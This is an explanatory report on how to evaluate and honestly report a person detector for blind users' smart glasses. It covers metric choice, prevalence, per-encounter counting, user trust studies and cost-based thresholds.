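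The full ROC area can hide differences at low false-alarm rates, where a cautious detector operates. One solution is to measure only part of the area, for example up to a false-alarm rate of 10%.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the ROC area and the precision-recall area should depend on which errors matter more, not on class imbalance. Suppose an empty frame scores just above an occupied one. Correcting their order improves the ROC area by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but improves the precision-recall area more if their scores are high. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the ROC area when misses matter more, as in cancer screening, because the cases at risk of being missed have low scores. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms matter more, as in choosing molecules for expensive drug trials.

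"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" identifies 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better than the ROC area under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. In the paper's simulations, choosing models by the precision-recall area also favoured groups in which the target was more common. A developer who pooled frames from busy streets and quiet buildings might get a similar bias towards the streets.

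For the corridor, the ROC area is a better choice than the precision-recall area. The usual argument for the precision-recall area does not apply because empty frames are scarce. One extra false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by two percentage points but barely changes precision. However, the estimate of the ROC area is based on only 50 empty frames.

The ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information once the prevalence is known. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) proves that a forecast that is better than another along the whole of one curve is also better along the whole of the other. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank two forecasts differently only when the forecasts' curves cross.

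Neither area depends on the threshold used in the finished product. A detector with an ROC area of 0.83 could miss 84% of occupied frames at a strict threshold and 9% at a lenient one. A high area with low recall suggests that changing the threshold might help, but a reader who sees only the area could overlook nearly all the misses a wearer would experience.

### Different errors with the same score

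Balanced accuracy ranked the three detectors correctly, but a value of 0.65 can come from very different errors. These three detectors all have it:

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses in 950 occupied frames | False alarms in 50 empty frames | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 4% | 627 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 65% | 35% | about 333 | about 18 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 96% | 66% | 38 | 33 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

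All three detectors have an informedness of 0.30 and a balanced accuracy of 0.65. An engineer who knew only the balanced accuracy could not tell whether to lower the threshold or raise it. MCC is different for the last detector but the same for the first two, although one of those misses nearly twice as many people as the other.

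## What should an honest report of such a result contain?

A reader can calculate any score that applies at a single threshold from the four counts, but can't recover the counts from only one of those scores.

### Seven things to report

1. The four counts. Rounded scores are a poor substitute. Baygin and colleagues took a test with 100 positive and 900 negative cases and looked for counts that would fit an accuracy of 0.89, a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Nine combinations fitted. With four decimals, only one did. On the invented walk, a detector with 323 hits and one false alarm would have a precision that rounds to 1.00. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review that tried to rebuild missing confusion matrices, found that many studies gave too few numbers to do so.

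2. The prevalence and how it arose. A prevalence of 95% may mean that the place is busy, or that the researchers sent someone down the corridor on every walk. Only a busy place tells the reader anything about the precision wearers will get. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) warns that many practitioners assume that a study group has the same prevalence as the general population.

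3. The scores of an always-yes baseline. A precision of 99.4% looks less impressive beside the baseline's 95%. Brabec and Machlica came across several papers whose methods had a lower accuracy than always choosing the more common class.

4. Recall and the false-alarm rate, each with an interval. On the invented walk, recall is 34% with a 95% interval of 31–37%, and the false-alarm rate is 4% with an interval of 1–13%. (These are Wilson intervals that treat the frames as independent.)

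5. The threshold, how the designers chose it, and on which data. If they try many thresholds on the test frames and report the best result, the wearer will probably get a worse one. Choosing the threshold on separate data avoids this, but it doesn't guarantee the same recall in the test.

6. Precision at the prevalence expected in use. If nobody knows that prevalence, a graph of precision against prevalence, as Brabec and colleagues recommend, lets readers look up their own case. The uncertainty should carry over too. At 5% prevalence the example detector's precision is 31%, but it could be anywhere from 12% to 62% if the false-alarm rate is anywhere in its interval.

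7. The number of empty frames, and how many of them contained a lookalike such as a poster. Without empty frames there is no false-alarm rate, and without lookalikes the rate covers only easy cases.

Restating precision for a new setting assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same there. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) modelled medical tests in populations where the causes of a disease were more or less common. Sensitivity and specificity changed in every scenario, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. A restated precision is therefore a prediction that still needs checking.

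### Three numbers from a search for ocean waves

Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, made such a forecast and then checked it. Their detector searches satellite radar images for internal solitary waves, which travel beneath the sea surface and leave bands of rough and smooth water above. Experts review what it finds. Only about one image in twenty contains a wave, but the team had trained and tested earlier detectors on equal numbers of images with and without one. They had fixed that ratio before anyone knew the real rate.

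They propose reporting three numbers:

- Precision on a balanced test. They calculated this from the scores on unbalanced data, as if half the images had contained a wave.
- Precision at the expected prevalence, with the same model and threshold. They set aside 1,537 images with a wave and 29,203 without, fixed the threshold on other data, and scored the set once.
- Precision in use, from the experts' verdicts after the model goes into service.

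These are the results, with recall in brackets:

| | Balanced test | Expected prevalence (5%) | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.794 (0.964) | not measured | 0.192 (0.963) |
| New model | 0.996 (0.827) | 0.927 (0.827) | 0.794 (0.669) |

Prevalence explains almost all of the old model's fall in precision from 0.794 to 0.192. The model's scores on balanced data imply a false-alarm rate of about 25%, and with that rate the formula gives a precision of 0.17 at 5% prevalence, so a short calculation would have predicted the problem. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased precision in use only to 0.464, so the team built a new model. Training on more varied images without waves helped, but moving the training ratio towards 5% did not.

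The new model's balanced F1 was 0.904, just above the team's interim target of 0.90. Its F1 at 5% prevalence was 0.874, so whether the model met the target depended on which F1 the team used.

Pinelo and colleagues had committed in advance to publishing the new model's precision in use, which was 0.794, below the forecast of 0.927. Prevalence can't explain this gap, because 19% of the images the experts reviewed contained a wave, which should have raised precision. The model had become worse at distinguishing images with a wave from those without, and its ROC area fell from 0.993 to 0.933. An earlier check on newer images had found that the false-alarm rate at the fixed threshold had risen from 0.34% to 1.0%.

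The precision in use is uncertain. The review queue favoured images that the model had scored highly, and Pinelo and colleagues think this makes the figure too high. The prevalence formula can't correct it. Applied to the reviewed images, the formula would give a precision of about 0.47 at 5% prevalence, but it assumes that the reviewed images without waves were typical, and the queue probably contained an unusual number of difficult ones.

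For the invented walk, precision would be 89.5% on a balanced set and 31% in a quiet building at 5% prevalence. The third number would have to come from real use, where someone would need to check frames where the detector reported nothing as well as its reports, because checking only the reports measures precision but not recall. The wave service can put precision first because the satellite returns to the same place every 12 days, which gives it another chance to detect a wave it missed. A report on smart glasses needs to give all three numbers for recall as well as precision.

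### Frames or encounters

A single timely detection may be enough for someone wearing the camera. Suppose the camera takes five frames as a person approaches, and the detector has an independent 34% chance of detecting them in each frame. The chance that it misses the person in all five is 0.66⁵, or about 13%, so it detects about 87% of people at least once.

But misses aren't independent, and the same recall per frame can go with very different results per encounter:

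| How recall varies | Recall per frame | People detected at least once in five frames |
|---|---|---|
| 34% in every frame | 34% | 87% |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 55% and 80% as the person approaches | 34% | 94% |
| 60% for half of the people, 8% for the rest | 34% | 67% |
| 100% for about a third of the people, 0% for the rest | 34% | 34% |

Differences between people lower the result, because a detector that misses someone once will probably miss them again, for example if a hood hides their face. Differences between the frames of one approach raise it, because the close frames make up for the distant ones. But the reports then come late. In the second row, the detector reports only 32% of people within the first three frames.

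The wave study shows how strongly misses can cluster. Pinelo and colleagues trained five copies of the new model, and each missed about a fifth of the 865 images with waves in their development data. If the misses had been independent, all five would have missed fewer than one image in common on average, but they all missed the same 106. The study ran five models on each image, rather than one model on five frames, so the effect may differ in size for glasses. Still, some targets are hard to detect, and another attempt helps little with those.

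An evaluator therefore has to count encounters directly and state how many there were, how many led to at least one report, and how far away the person was at the first report.

If one report in five frames is enough to count as a detection, one false report in five empty frames should count as a false alarm. With a per-frame false-alarm rate of 4% and independent frames, this would happen in 18% of empty five-frame stretches. At one frame a second, the detector would make 144 false reports per hour in an empty corridor.

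### Pooled or split results

A recall of 34% is an average over easy and hard frames. Suppose that 350 of the 950 occupied frames on the invented walk show someone nearby, and the detector has a recall of 60% on those and 19% on the other 600, which show someone far away. If 600 frames had shown someone nearby and 350 someone far away, the same detector would have had a recall of 45%. Changing the length of the corridor can therefore change the score as much as improving the detector would.

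*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) recommends splitting detection results by size when the targets vary a lot in size. A person's size in a picture depends mostly on their distance from the camera. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) gives a medical example where pooling sizes hides serious misses. An algorithm that marks tumours in a scan can miss small tumours completely and still get a high recall if the evaluator counts small units of volume, because large tumours contain most of the volume. The misses show up when the evaluator counts whole tumours instead.

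Pooling can also hide differences between users. Baygin and colleagues constructed a test with ten participants and 700 data segments, in which three participants supplied most of the segments. The pooled accuracy was 86%, but the average of the participants' accuracies was 69%. The interval for the pooled accuracy was 83–88% when they treated the segments as independent and 68–92% when they resampled whole participants. In a corridor, slow walkers supply more frames, so they have more influence on the pooled recall.

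Blind wearers also differ greatly in how they aim a head-worn camera, so a report should give each wearer's recall, or at least the range. It should also break recall down by conditions such as lighting. Each split leaves fewer frames per group, which widens the intervals. An evaluator who tries enough splits will also find a flattering one by chance, so it helps to choose them before seeing the results.

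### Scoring the later stages

After detecting a person, a system may estimate their direction or distance. A report should score that estimate both over all occupied frames and over only those where the system detected the person, as Lee and colleagues did for position.

If a report gives only the direction accuracy among hits, an improvement can look like a decline. Suppose the example system gets the direction right in 90% of its 323 hits. With a better detector, it has 600 hits, many of them frames where the person is far away, and it gets the direction right in 80% of them. Accuracy among hits falls from 90% to 80%, while the share of occupied frames with a correct direction rises from 31% to 51%.

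Maier-Hein and colleagues address a similar problem in medical imaging, where an algorithm finds objects and then outlines them. They recommend scoring both the detection and the outlines of the detected objects. They also warn that a test that counts individual objects has no true negatives, so it can't be used to calculate specificity. A team that scores only the boxes its detector draws around people would also need to score presence in each frame to get a false-alarm rate.

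### What current guidelines ask for

No guideline described here is specifically about assistive glasses. The closest ones come from medicine, where tests are also used to detect whether something is present. *Metrics Reloaded* was developed by more than 70 experts, and its final version appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2024. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing standard for studies of diagnostic tests with 18 new or modified items. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process. The guideline's wording appears in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. The 2026 guide by Baygin and colleagues is a tutorial, not a consensus standard, but its checklist is the most specific of the three about thresholds and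 units of evaluation.

| To report | STARD-AI checklist | Maier-Hein and colleagues | Baygin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | "Cross tabulation of the index test results" against the true answers (item 30) | "report the full confusion matrix" | "the confusion matrix or a prediction file" |
| Prevalence | Whether the data match the "intended use population" (item 28) | Whether prevalences "reflect the population of interest" | "number of cases per class and the prevalence" |
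| Uncertainty | "95% confidence intervals" (item 31) | "confidence intervals for all metrics" | An interval, its method and "the resampling unit" |
| Threshold | "Definition of and rationale for test positivity cut-offs" (item 15c) | A score across all thresholds as well | The threshold, "the rule that chose it" and the data used |
| Repeated cases | No item on frames or encounters | "Respect the hierarchical data structure" | "segment, participant or fold level" |

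STARD-AI also lists the "distribution of alternative diagnoses in those without the target condition" (item 26b). For a person detector, the equivalent would be the number of empty frames with posters, mirrors and mannequins. Item 26a covers the severity of disease among those who have it, which corresponds roughly to how far away or how hidden the people were.

The STARD-AI checklist has no item for an always-yes baseline, and Baygin and colleagues ask for a baseline only alongside average precision. A study could therefore follow STARD-AI and still leave readers to work out that always predicting presence would give 95% precision.

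Researchers don't always follow published checklists. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* reviewed 13 studies of a lung disease against TRIPOD+AI, a related guideline for prediction models. The studies met 54.3% of the guideline on average, and handling of class imbalance was one of the main gaps. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. For a presence detector, though, most of the essential information fits into one paragraph.

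### A claim rewritten

Suppose the makers of the glasses in the running example write:

> The system detects people with 99% precision.

The number is correct, but many readers will take it to mean that the glasses find 99% of people. An honest version needs a few more facts about the invented test. Suppose that the makers set the threshold on earlier recordings, and that the corridor had no posters or mirrors. They could then write:

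> In a corridor where someone was almost always approaching, the glasses recorded 1,000 frames, 950 with a person in view. They detected a person in 323 of the 950 (recall 34%, 95% interval 31–37%) and gave 2 false alarms in the 50 empty frames (4%, interval 1–13%). The intervals treat frames as independent, so they are probably too narrow. The threshold came from earlier recordings. When the glasses reported a person, they were right 99% of the time, but a device that reported a person in every frame would have been right 95% of the time. When the glasses did not report a person, someone was there 93% of the time. In a building where only 5% of frames contain a person, about 31% of reports would be right if both error rates stayed the same. The corridor had no posters or mirrors, and the test did not measure how many people the glasses detected at least once.

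The 93% applies only at this prevalence and would be lower where the target is less common. *Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (2018) points out that at 100% prevalence, every negative result is a miss.

If there is room for only one sentence, it should give the recall and the meaning of silence:

> In a busy corridor, the glasses detected a person in 34% of the frames that contained one. When they detected no one, there was still a 93% chance that someone was there.

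## What do misses and false alarms cost users who cannot check by sight?

A wearer of the glasses in the running example may act on a report when nobody is there, or take silence to mean that the corridor is empty when someone is standing in it. The harm from either mistake depends on the situation and on whether she ever finds out about it.

### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means carrying on without one in the belief that nothing is there. Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction in the early 2000s. In principle, false alarms reduce compliance because people learn that alerts are often wrong, and misses reduce reliance because people learn that something may be there even without an alert.

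How much the wearer should trust the detector's reports and its silence depends on the place. In the busy corridor, its reports are almost always right, but someone is usually there when it is silent, so she should believe the reports and ignore the silence. In the quiet building, where only 5% of frames contain a person, she should do roughly the opposite.

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of compliance after repeated false alarms. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task and a monitoring task with an automated aid. An aid that tended to miss problems seemed to reduce only reliance, while one that tended to raise false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more. But *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no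 cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers, although many of their alerts were false.

Controllers can check an alert against the aircraft on a radar screen, and the students could look at what their aid was monitoring. A blind wearer often cannot make such a check, so her trust may never adjust to the detector's real error rates.

### Noticing a wrong answer

Hong and Kacorri measured how often blind people notice when an app misidentifies an object they can hold. At home, 12 blind and low-vision participants used a phone app to identify 15 grocery items, twice each. The app returned "Don't know" if its confidence was below 0.4 or if its scores were spread too evenly over the possible labels. When it did, participants took more photos until they got a label. They then judged whether the label was right and said how certain they were.

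The app was right in 76% of trials, and participants noticed 49% of its errors on average, with large differences between people. These are the average numbers of trials per participant:

| | Label was right | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted it | 21.8 | 3.7 |
| Participant rejected it | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Hong and Kacorri call the 3.7 trials "false positives" because the participant accepted a wrong label. An object was always in front of the camera, so these are not false alarms in the sense used for a presence detector.

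A participant who believed every label would have been wrong about 23% of the time. When participants checked the labels themselves, 14% of those they accepted were wrong. Their certainty was a poor guide to whether a label was right, since they felt certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a right label and in 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one.

Participants did not get better at noticing errors with practice. They noticed 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, which is not a significant difference. They did decide faster the second time. Nobody had corrected them between rounds, so they had little to learn from. Even so, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

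Some errors were easy to catch by touch. One participant could tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth moved more like a liquid. Cans of the same shape and weight were harder to tell apart, and another participant realised something was wrong only when the app identified two different cans as the same flavour. A wearer cannot check for a passerby by touch, or take a second photo once the passerby has gone.

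The "Don't know" answers were useful because they let participants know that the app had failed and that it was worth trying again. Participants heard one 216 times, and in all but ten cases they changed something before the next photo, most often by turning the object to show another side. GlAccess, the smart-glasses prototype, was silent when it found no face, so its wearers had no reason to turn their heads and try again.

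### Explaining away a wrong caption

People who cannot check an answer directly can still judge whether it makes sense. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) tested how well this works. They showed six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with automatically captioned pictures. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that a computer had written the captions and that some would be wrong.

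The participants mostly believed the captions anyway. One tweet by Hillary Clinton argued against the idea that "our best days are behind us". Its photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of this by imagining the skateboarder as an older man. She had said she trusted the captions only 50% and never shared a photo without asking her daughter about it, yet she said she would probably have shared this one. Another participant explained, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference".

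MacLeod and colleagues then tested in an online experiment whether wording could make people more sceptical. One hundred blind and visually impaired people each rated ten captioned tweets. Some read captions that stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others read ones that stressed the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Stressing the chance of being wrong lowered average trust in captions that did not fit the tweet from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, but made no difference to trust in captions that did fit. Expressing the chance in plain words worked as well as using percentages.

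The effect is in the useful direction but small. The published statistics also imply that the test treated about 400 ratings from 100 people as independent. Like counting every frame of one walk separately, this probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

Careful wording can help only when there is a message. A wearer who hears "there may be a person ahead" can be sceptical, but if the detector misses the person, she hears no message and so gets no warning.

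### Other ways to check

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people who often use apps that describe pictures or read text aloud. They had developed several ways of checking the results:

- trying an app first on familiar things, where a mistake would do little harm
- using touch and other non-visual skills
- asking a sighted person, though only in some situations
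- comparing the answers of different apps or devices

Participants disagreed about whether apps should give a confidence rating with each answer. Some thought a rating would save time because they could quickly discard doubtful results. Others thought listening to it would interrupt what they were doing.

These methods take time, so they suit reading a letter better than meeting someone in a corridor. A wearer could learn how reliable her glasses are by testing them at home with a friend, much as Alharbi and colleagues describe. But recall depends heavily on distance, so a test in a living room could make the glasses seem more reliable than they are in a long corridor.

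Participants in Lee and colleagues' smart-glasses study had few ways to check the visual estimates while walking, and seven of the ten said they had no guaranteed way to verify them. One thought the glasses had "goofed" once but could not tell whether there had just been more people in the hallway. Seven participants felt confident interpreting names, which were easier to check because they could compare the name with the person's voice.

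Six participants said they combined several estimates instead of relying on one. One of them would wait for another estimate if a report seemed doubtful. Combining estimates can filter out a false alarm or correct a wrong distance. It helps less with a miss, because a wearer who has heard nothing has no particular reason to wait for a second reading.

### Errors in everyday use

Newer apps can answer questions about a photo in conversation. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave such an app to 20 experienced blind and low-vision users for two weeks each and collected 551 diary entries. The app used GPT-4o, and the study ran from October to December 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since, so its error rates are probably out of date.

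Participants asked 549 questions that the photos could answer. The app answered 56.6% of them entirely correctly, gave at least some false information in answer to 22.2%, and declined to answer 10.8%. Participants still rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings were rare and typically followed wrong answers that the participant had checked immediately, by acting on them or asking a sighted person.

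One of these cases was a miss. A participant photographed some cheese and asked whether it had any blue mould. The app reported no visible mould, but a friend nearby could see some. Without the friend, the participant might have eaten the cheese and given the answer a good rating.

The app often declined to read text that it classed as sensitive, such as names and addresses, but it still gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable. The 10.8% is therefore weak evidence of how users would respond to an app that stays silent when it is uncertain.

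The study also scored the short descriptions that the app gave of each photo before any questions, and 91.8% of them got full marks. Descriptions lost marks only for details that were not in the photo. One that left out the most important object could still get full marks, just as a detector can have perfect precision while missing most people. Omissions bothered users, one of whom wrote that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth".

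### The cost of an alert

Even a correct alert takes some attention. Skovfoged, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Cost of Knowing*, measured this with a white cane whose handle vibrated when it pointed at an obstacle up to 2 or 4 metres away. Participants walked a seven-metre course with six cardboard boxes on the floor. Sensors tracked the cane's position relative to the boxes, so the alerts did not depend on a detector that might be wrong.

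| Participants | Aid | Walking speed (m/s) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 visually impaired | Ordinary cane | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| 6 visually impaired | Alerts for any box the cane points at | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 6 visually impaired | Alerts only for boxes in the walker's path | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 10 sighted, blindfolded | Ordinary cane | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 10 sighted, blindfolded | Alerts for any box the cane points at | 0.28 | 1.6 |
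| 10 sighted, blindfolded | Alerts only for boxes in the walker's path | 0.31 | 1.2 |

The visually impaired participants walked about 7% more slowly with the alerts, taking one extra second to cover the seven metres, and they bumped into boxes about as often as before. Skovfoged and colleagues conclude that designers should minimize extra and unnecessary alerts. False alarms would presumably slow people down too, without any chance of helping them.

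The result applies to obstacles that an ordinary cane can find, since every box stood on the floor. Alerts are more useful for obstacles higher up. In an earlier experiment by Roentgen and colleagues, which Skovfoged and colleagues review, eight participants had 7.8 collisions when using an ordinary cane and 4.2 when using an electronic one. They also walked more slowly with the electronic cane, at 0.49 metres per second instead of 0.62.

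An ordinary cane also misses things. Skovfoged and colleagues cite research in which sweeping a cane covered only about 70% of the ground in the walker's path, and 30–40% of ground obstacles taller than 18 cm went undetected. Blind people are therefore used to an aid with imperfect recall. A person who walks into a box knows that the cane missed it and can slow down or sweep more carefully, but may have no evidence that a detector missed a passerby.

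### Which errors people mind

*Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016) reports a survey of 41 blind people about three types of error that an indoor navigation aid might make. How acceptable they found an error depended on its type and the setting. Respondents were predicting how they would react in imagined situations, so they might react differently to a device they use every day.

Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues (2017) studied the influence of the setting further in *Embracing Errors*. According to Alharbi and colleagues' summary, blind people accepted low-risk errors but rejected those that could lead to social stigma, such as a wrong label on a toilet door.

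Both kinds of error by a person detector can embarrass the wearer. After a false alarm, she may greet someone who isn't there while other people watch. After a miss, she may walk past a colleague without a word or talk to herself in a lift, unaware that someone else is there. Which error is worse probably depends on the place and on who is nearby.

People also differ in how much error they will accept to get more information. When MacLeod and colleagues asked their six participants about captions, one preferred some risk of error because he expected the captions to be fairly accurate most of the time. Another wanted less information as long as it was right. A third had just learned how wrong some of the captions were, but still preferred more information because he could decide for himself whether to trust it. That reasoning applies less well to a person detector that stays silent, because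 silence gives the wearer nothing to evaluate.

### Silent people

Branham, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, in *Is Someone There?*, come closest to describing how users can be worse off when a detector misses a person. They surveyed 58 blind and low-vision people about possible uses of face recognition, then interviewed ten blind people. In the survey, 36 statements mentioned becoming or staying aware that other people were present, such as silent people in lifts and shop staff behind a counter. Another 35 mentioned looking for someone, often to get help.

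The effect of a miss depends on what the user needs. A person looking for help loses some time and may walk past a shop assistant who could have answered a question. Someone worried about her safety does not learn that a stranger is close. Six of the ten interviewees were concerned about silent people around them. One said that when people are quiet, you cannot track them or "know if they are a threat". All ten described times when other people had threatened their safety.

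Branham and colleagues point out that blind people are often aware of others nearby, though crowds make this harder. A detector therefore helps most when the other person is silent or the surroundings are noisy. The wearer is also least likely to discover a miss in these situations, because she relies mainly on hearing to notice that the glasses have failed.

The survey and interviews are good evidence that many blind people want to know who is around them, although the survey began by introducing face recognition, which may have encouraged people to think of uses for it. Neither covered how many errors people would accept, so the results do not show how often a detector could fail before it stopped being useful or made someone less safe.

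### Why users report so few misses

The smart glasses missed about two thirds of the frames with a person in them, but Lee and colleagues quote no participant who clearly describes a missed passerby. One participant could not recall the glasses ever being wrong. Another noticed a false alarm. He could tell that the person he had been talking to had walked away, but because of a delay the glasses still reported someone in front of him.

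Those walks were also a poor test of reliance on the glasses. Somebody came down the corridor every time, so after a few walks the participants probably expected a person whether or not the glasses spoke. To find out whether people come to trust the glasses' silence, researchers would need to include some walks on which nobody comes.

Interviews about everyday use have a similar gap. Hong and Kacorri asked 12 participants about the camera apps they regularly used, which gave 20 participant-app pairs. In six pairs, the participant reported never encountering a misrecognition. But one participant said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know," and Hong and Kacorri note that participants may not have noticed every error.

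The errors users report can therefore mislead designers. In every 1,000 frames from the quiet building, the example detector raises 38 false alarms and misses a person 33 times. Suppose the wearer discovers 80% of the false alarms, because nobody answers her, but only 5% of the misses. She would know of about 30 false alarms and two misses, although the two errors are almost equally common. A designer who relied on her complaints would raise the threshold, and the detector would miss even more people.

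## When is it acceptable for an assistive detector to speak only if it is sure?

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms for the wearer but more misses. Whether that is better for her depends on how bad each kind of error is for her and how often someone is there.

### A threshold from two costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that a decision should have the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a person is in the frame, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. A report costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, and silence costs p × C_miss. The report is cheaper when:

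p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the detector should report a person when the probability that someone is there is above 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1, so the detector should sometimes report a person who is probably not there. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

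The rule needs accurate probabilities, but many detectors' scores only rank frames in roughly the right order. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe a method that works with such scores. It tries many thresholds on training data and keeps the one with the lowest total error, with misses and false alarms weighted by how serious they are. Ling and Sheng also note that prevalence and these weights are interchangeable. Moving a detector from a place where half the frames are occupied to one where 95% are has the same effect on the best threshold as giving each miss 19 times the weight.

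Signal detection theory, which models yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence, expresses the same rule with a likelihood ratio. This is how many times more common a given score is among occupied frames than among empty ones:

p / (1 − p) = (occupied frames / empty frames) × likelihood ratio

On the invented walk, someone is present in 95% of frames, so the prior odds of presence are 19 to 1. A score that is equally common in frames with and without a person has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves those odds unchanged. A conservative detector speaks only when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold above 1, which is justified on this walk only if a false alarm is more than 19 times as harmful as a miss.

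The running detector's threshold is much stricter than that. If its scores follow the two normal distributions described earlier, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is about 4.3, which would be the best setting if a false alarm were about 81 times as bad as a miss. If the two errors were equally bad, the best threshold would be so low that the detector would report someone in 948 of the 950 occupied frames and 47 of the 50 empty ones.

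### Following the detector, or not

A wearer doesn't have to follow the glasses. She could assume that someone is always there, or ignore the glasses and act as if nobody is. If r is the cost of a false alarm measured in misses, the walk costs her:

- 627 + 2r if she follows the detector
- 50r if she assumes that someone is always there
- 950 if she acts as if nobody is

Following the detector beats the first assumption when r is over 13 and beats the second when r is under about 162. The same steps give the ranges for other places:

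| Prevalence | Better to assume someone is there | Better to follow the detector | Better to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | r below 13 | 13 to 162 | above 162 |
| 50% | r below 0.69 | 0.69 to 8.5 | above 8.5 |
| 5% | r below 0.036 | 0.036 to 0.45 | above 0.45 |

The upper limits are very uncertain because they depend on only two false alarms. Across the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate, the 162 could be from about 48 to 590, but the 13 hardly changes.

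These ranges assume that a given error does the same harm in every frame and that the wearer acts on every output. In practice, missing a colleague in four frames and announcing him in the fifth may do no harm, while one miss at the top of a staircase could be disastrous. If the wearer treats silence as no information and keeps listening or sweeping her cane, a miss leaves her no worse off than she would be without the glasses.

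### Four uses

The penalties in this table are invented, and the obstacle row is for a hypothetical detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate as the person detector.

| Use | r | At 95% prevalence | At 50% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting someone in a corridor | 5 | Assume someone is there | Follow the detector | Ignore it |
| Keeping a distance from others | 1 | Assume someone is there | Follow the detector | Ignore it |
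| Avoiding an obstacle or vehicle | 0.01 | Assume it is there | Assume it is there | Assume it is there |
| Checking that one is alone | 0.05 | Assume someone is there | Assume someone is there | Follow the detector |

In the busy corridor, where the detector's precision was 99.4%, following the detector is not the best choice for any of the four uses.

Speaking only when sure comes closest to being acceptable when the wearer uses the detector to greet people. A wearer who would rather miss 20 people than greet an empty space once should greet only when the detector speaks. Greeting an empty space may be less embarrassing than it first seems, though, because nobody sees the mistake if the corridor is truly empty.

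Someone trying to keep her distance from other people loses little if she steps aside when no one is there, so she has little reason to want a detector that speaks only when it is sure. Only nearby people matter to her, and they are easier to recognise but, as the GlAccess test showed, more often outside the camera's view.

A careful cane user already follows the advice in the table to assume that an obstacle is always there. A detector that adds an occasional correct warning to that habit can be useful even with a recall of 34%. It becomes dangerous if the user sweeps less carefully because the detector is silent.

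Checking that one is alone, perhaps before a private phone call, is different because the wearer has to rely on the detector's silence. Silence from the running detector multiplies the odds that someone is there by 0.66 / 0.96, or 0.69. In the quiet building, that lowers the chance from 5% to 3.5%, so the wearer learns almost nothing. At 50% prevalence, silence lowers the chance only to 41%.

For this use, the detector should say "nobody here" only if it is sure, so it has to report people on weak evidence. Under the normal model, with a recall of 99%, a "nobody here" report would lower the chance that someone is present from 5% to 0.3%. But the false-alarm rate would be 84%, so the detector would correctly report only about one in six empty frames as empty. Improving the detector would help far more than adjusting its threshold.

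### What makes silence acceptable

An assistive detector can stay silent when it is unsure only if a miss has minor consequences, another sense or aid covers it, or the detector gets another chance in time. The user must also know that silence doesn't mean nothing is there, because otherwise the detector can make her less careful than she would be without it.

How much a miss matters depends on who was missed. Passing a colleague without a word is a small loss, but failing to notice a silent stranger standing close by may be a larger one. A presence detector cannot tell a colleague from a stranger, so the condition that misses matter little holds in a friendly office corridor but fails when the detector is used for personal safety.

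*From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 108 studies of navigation aids and describes what the older aids cover. A cane finds barriers, dips and changes in the ground. A guide dog steers round still and moving obstacles and stops at crossings. Hearing picks up traffic and echoes, including from things outside a camera's view. The cane's main gap is at head height, where it misses low signs and other hanging objects.

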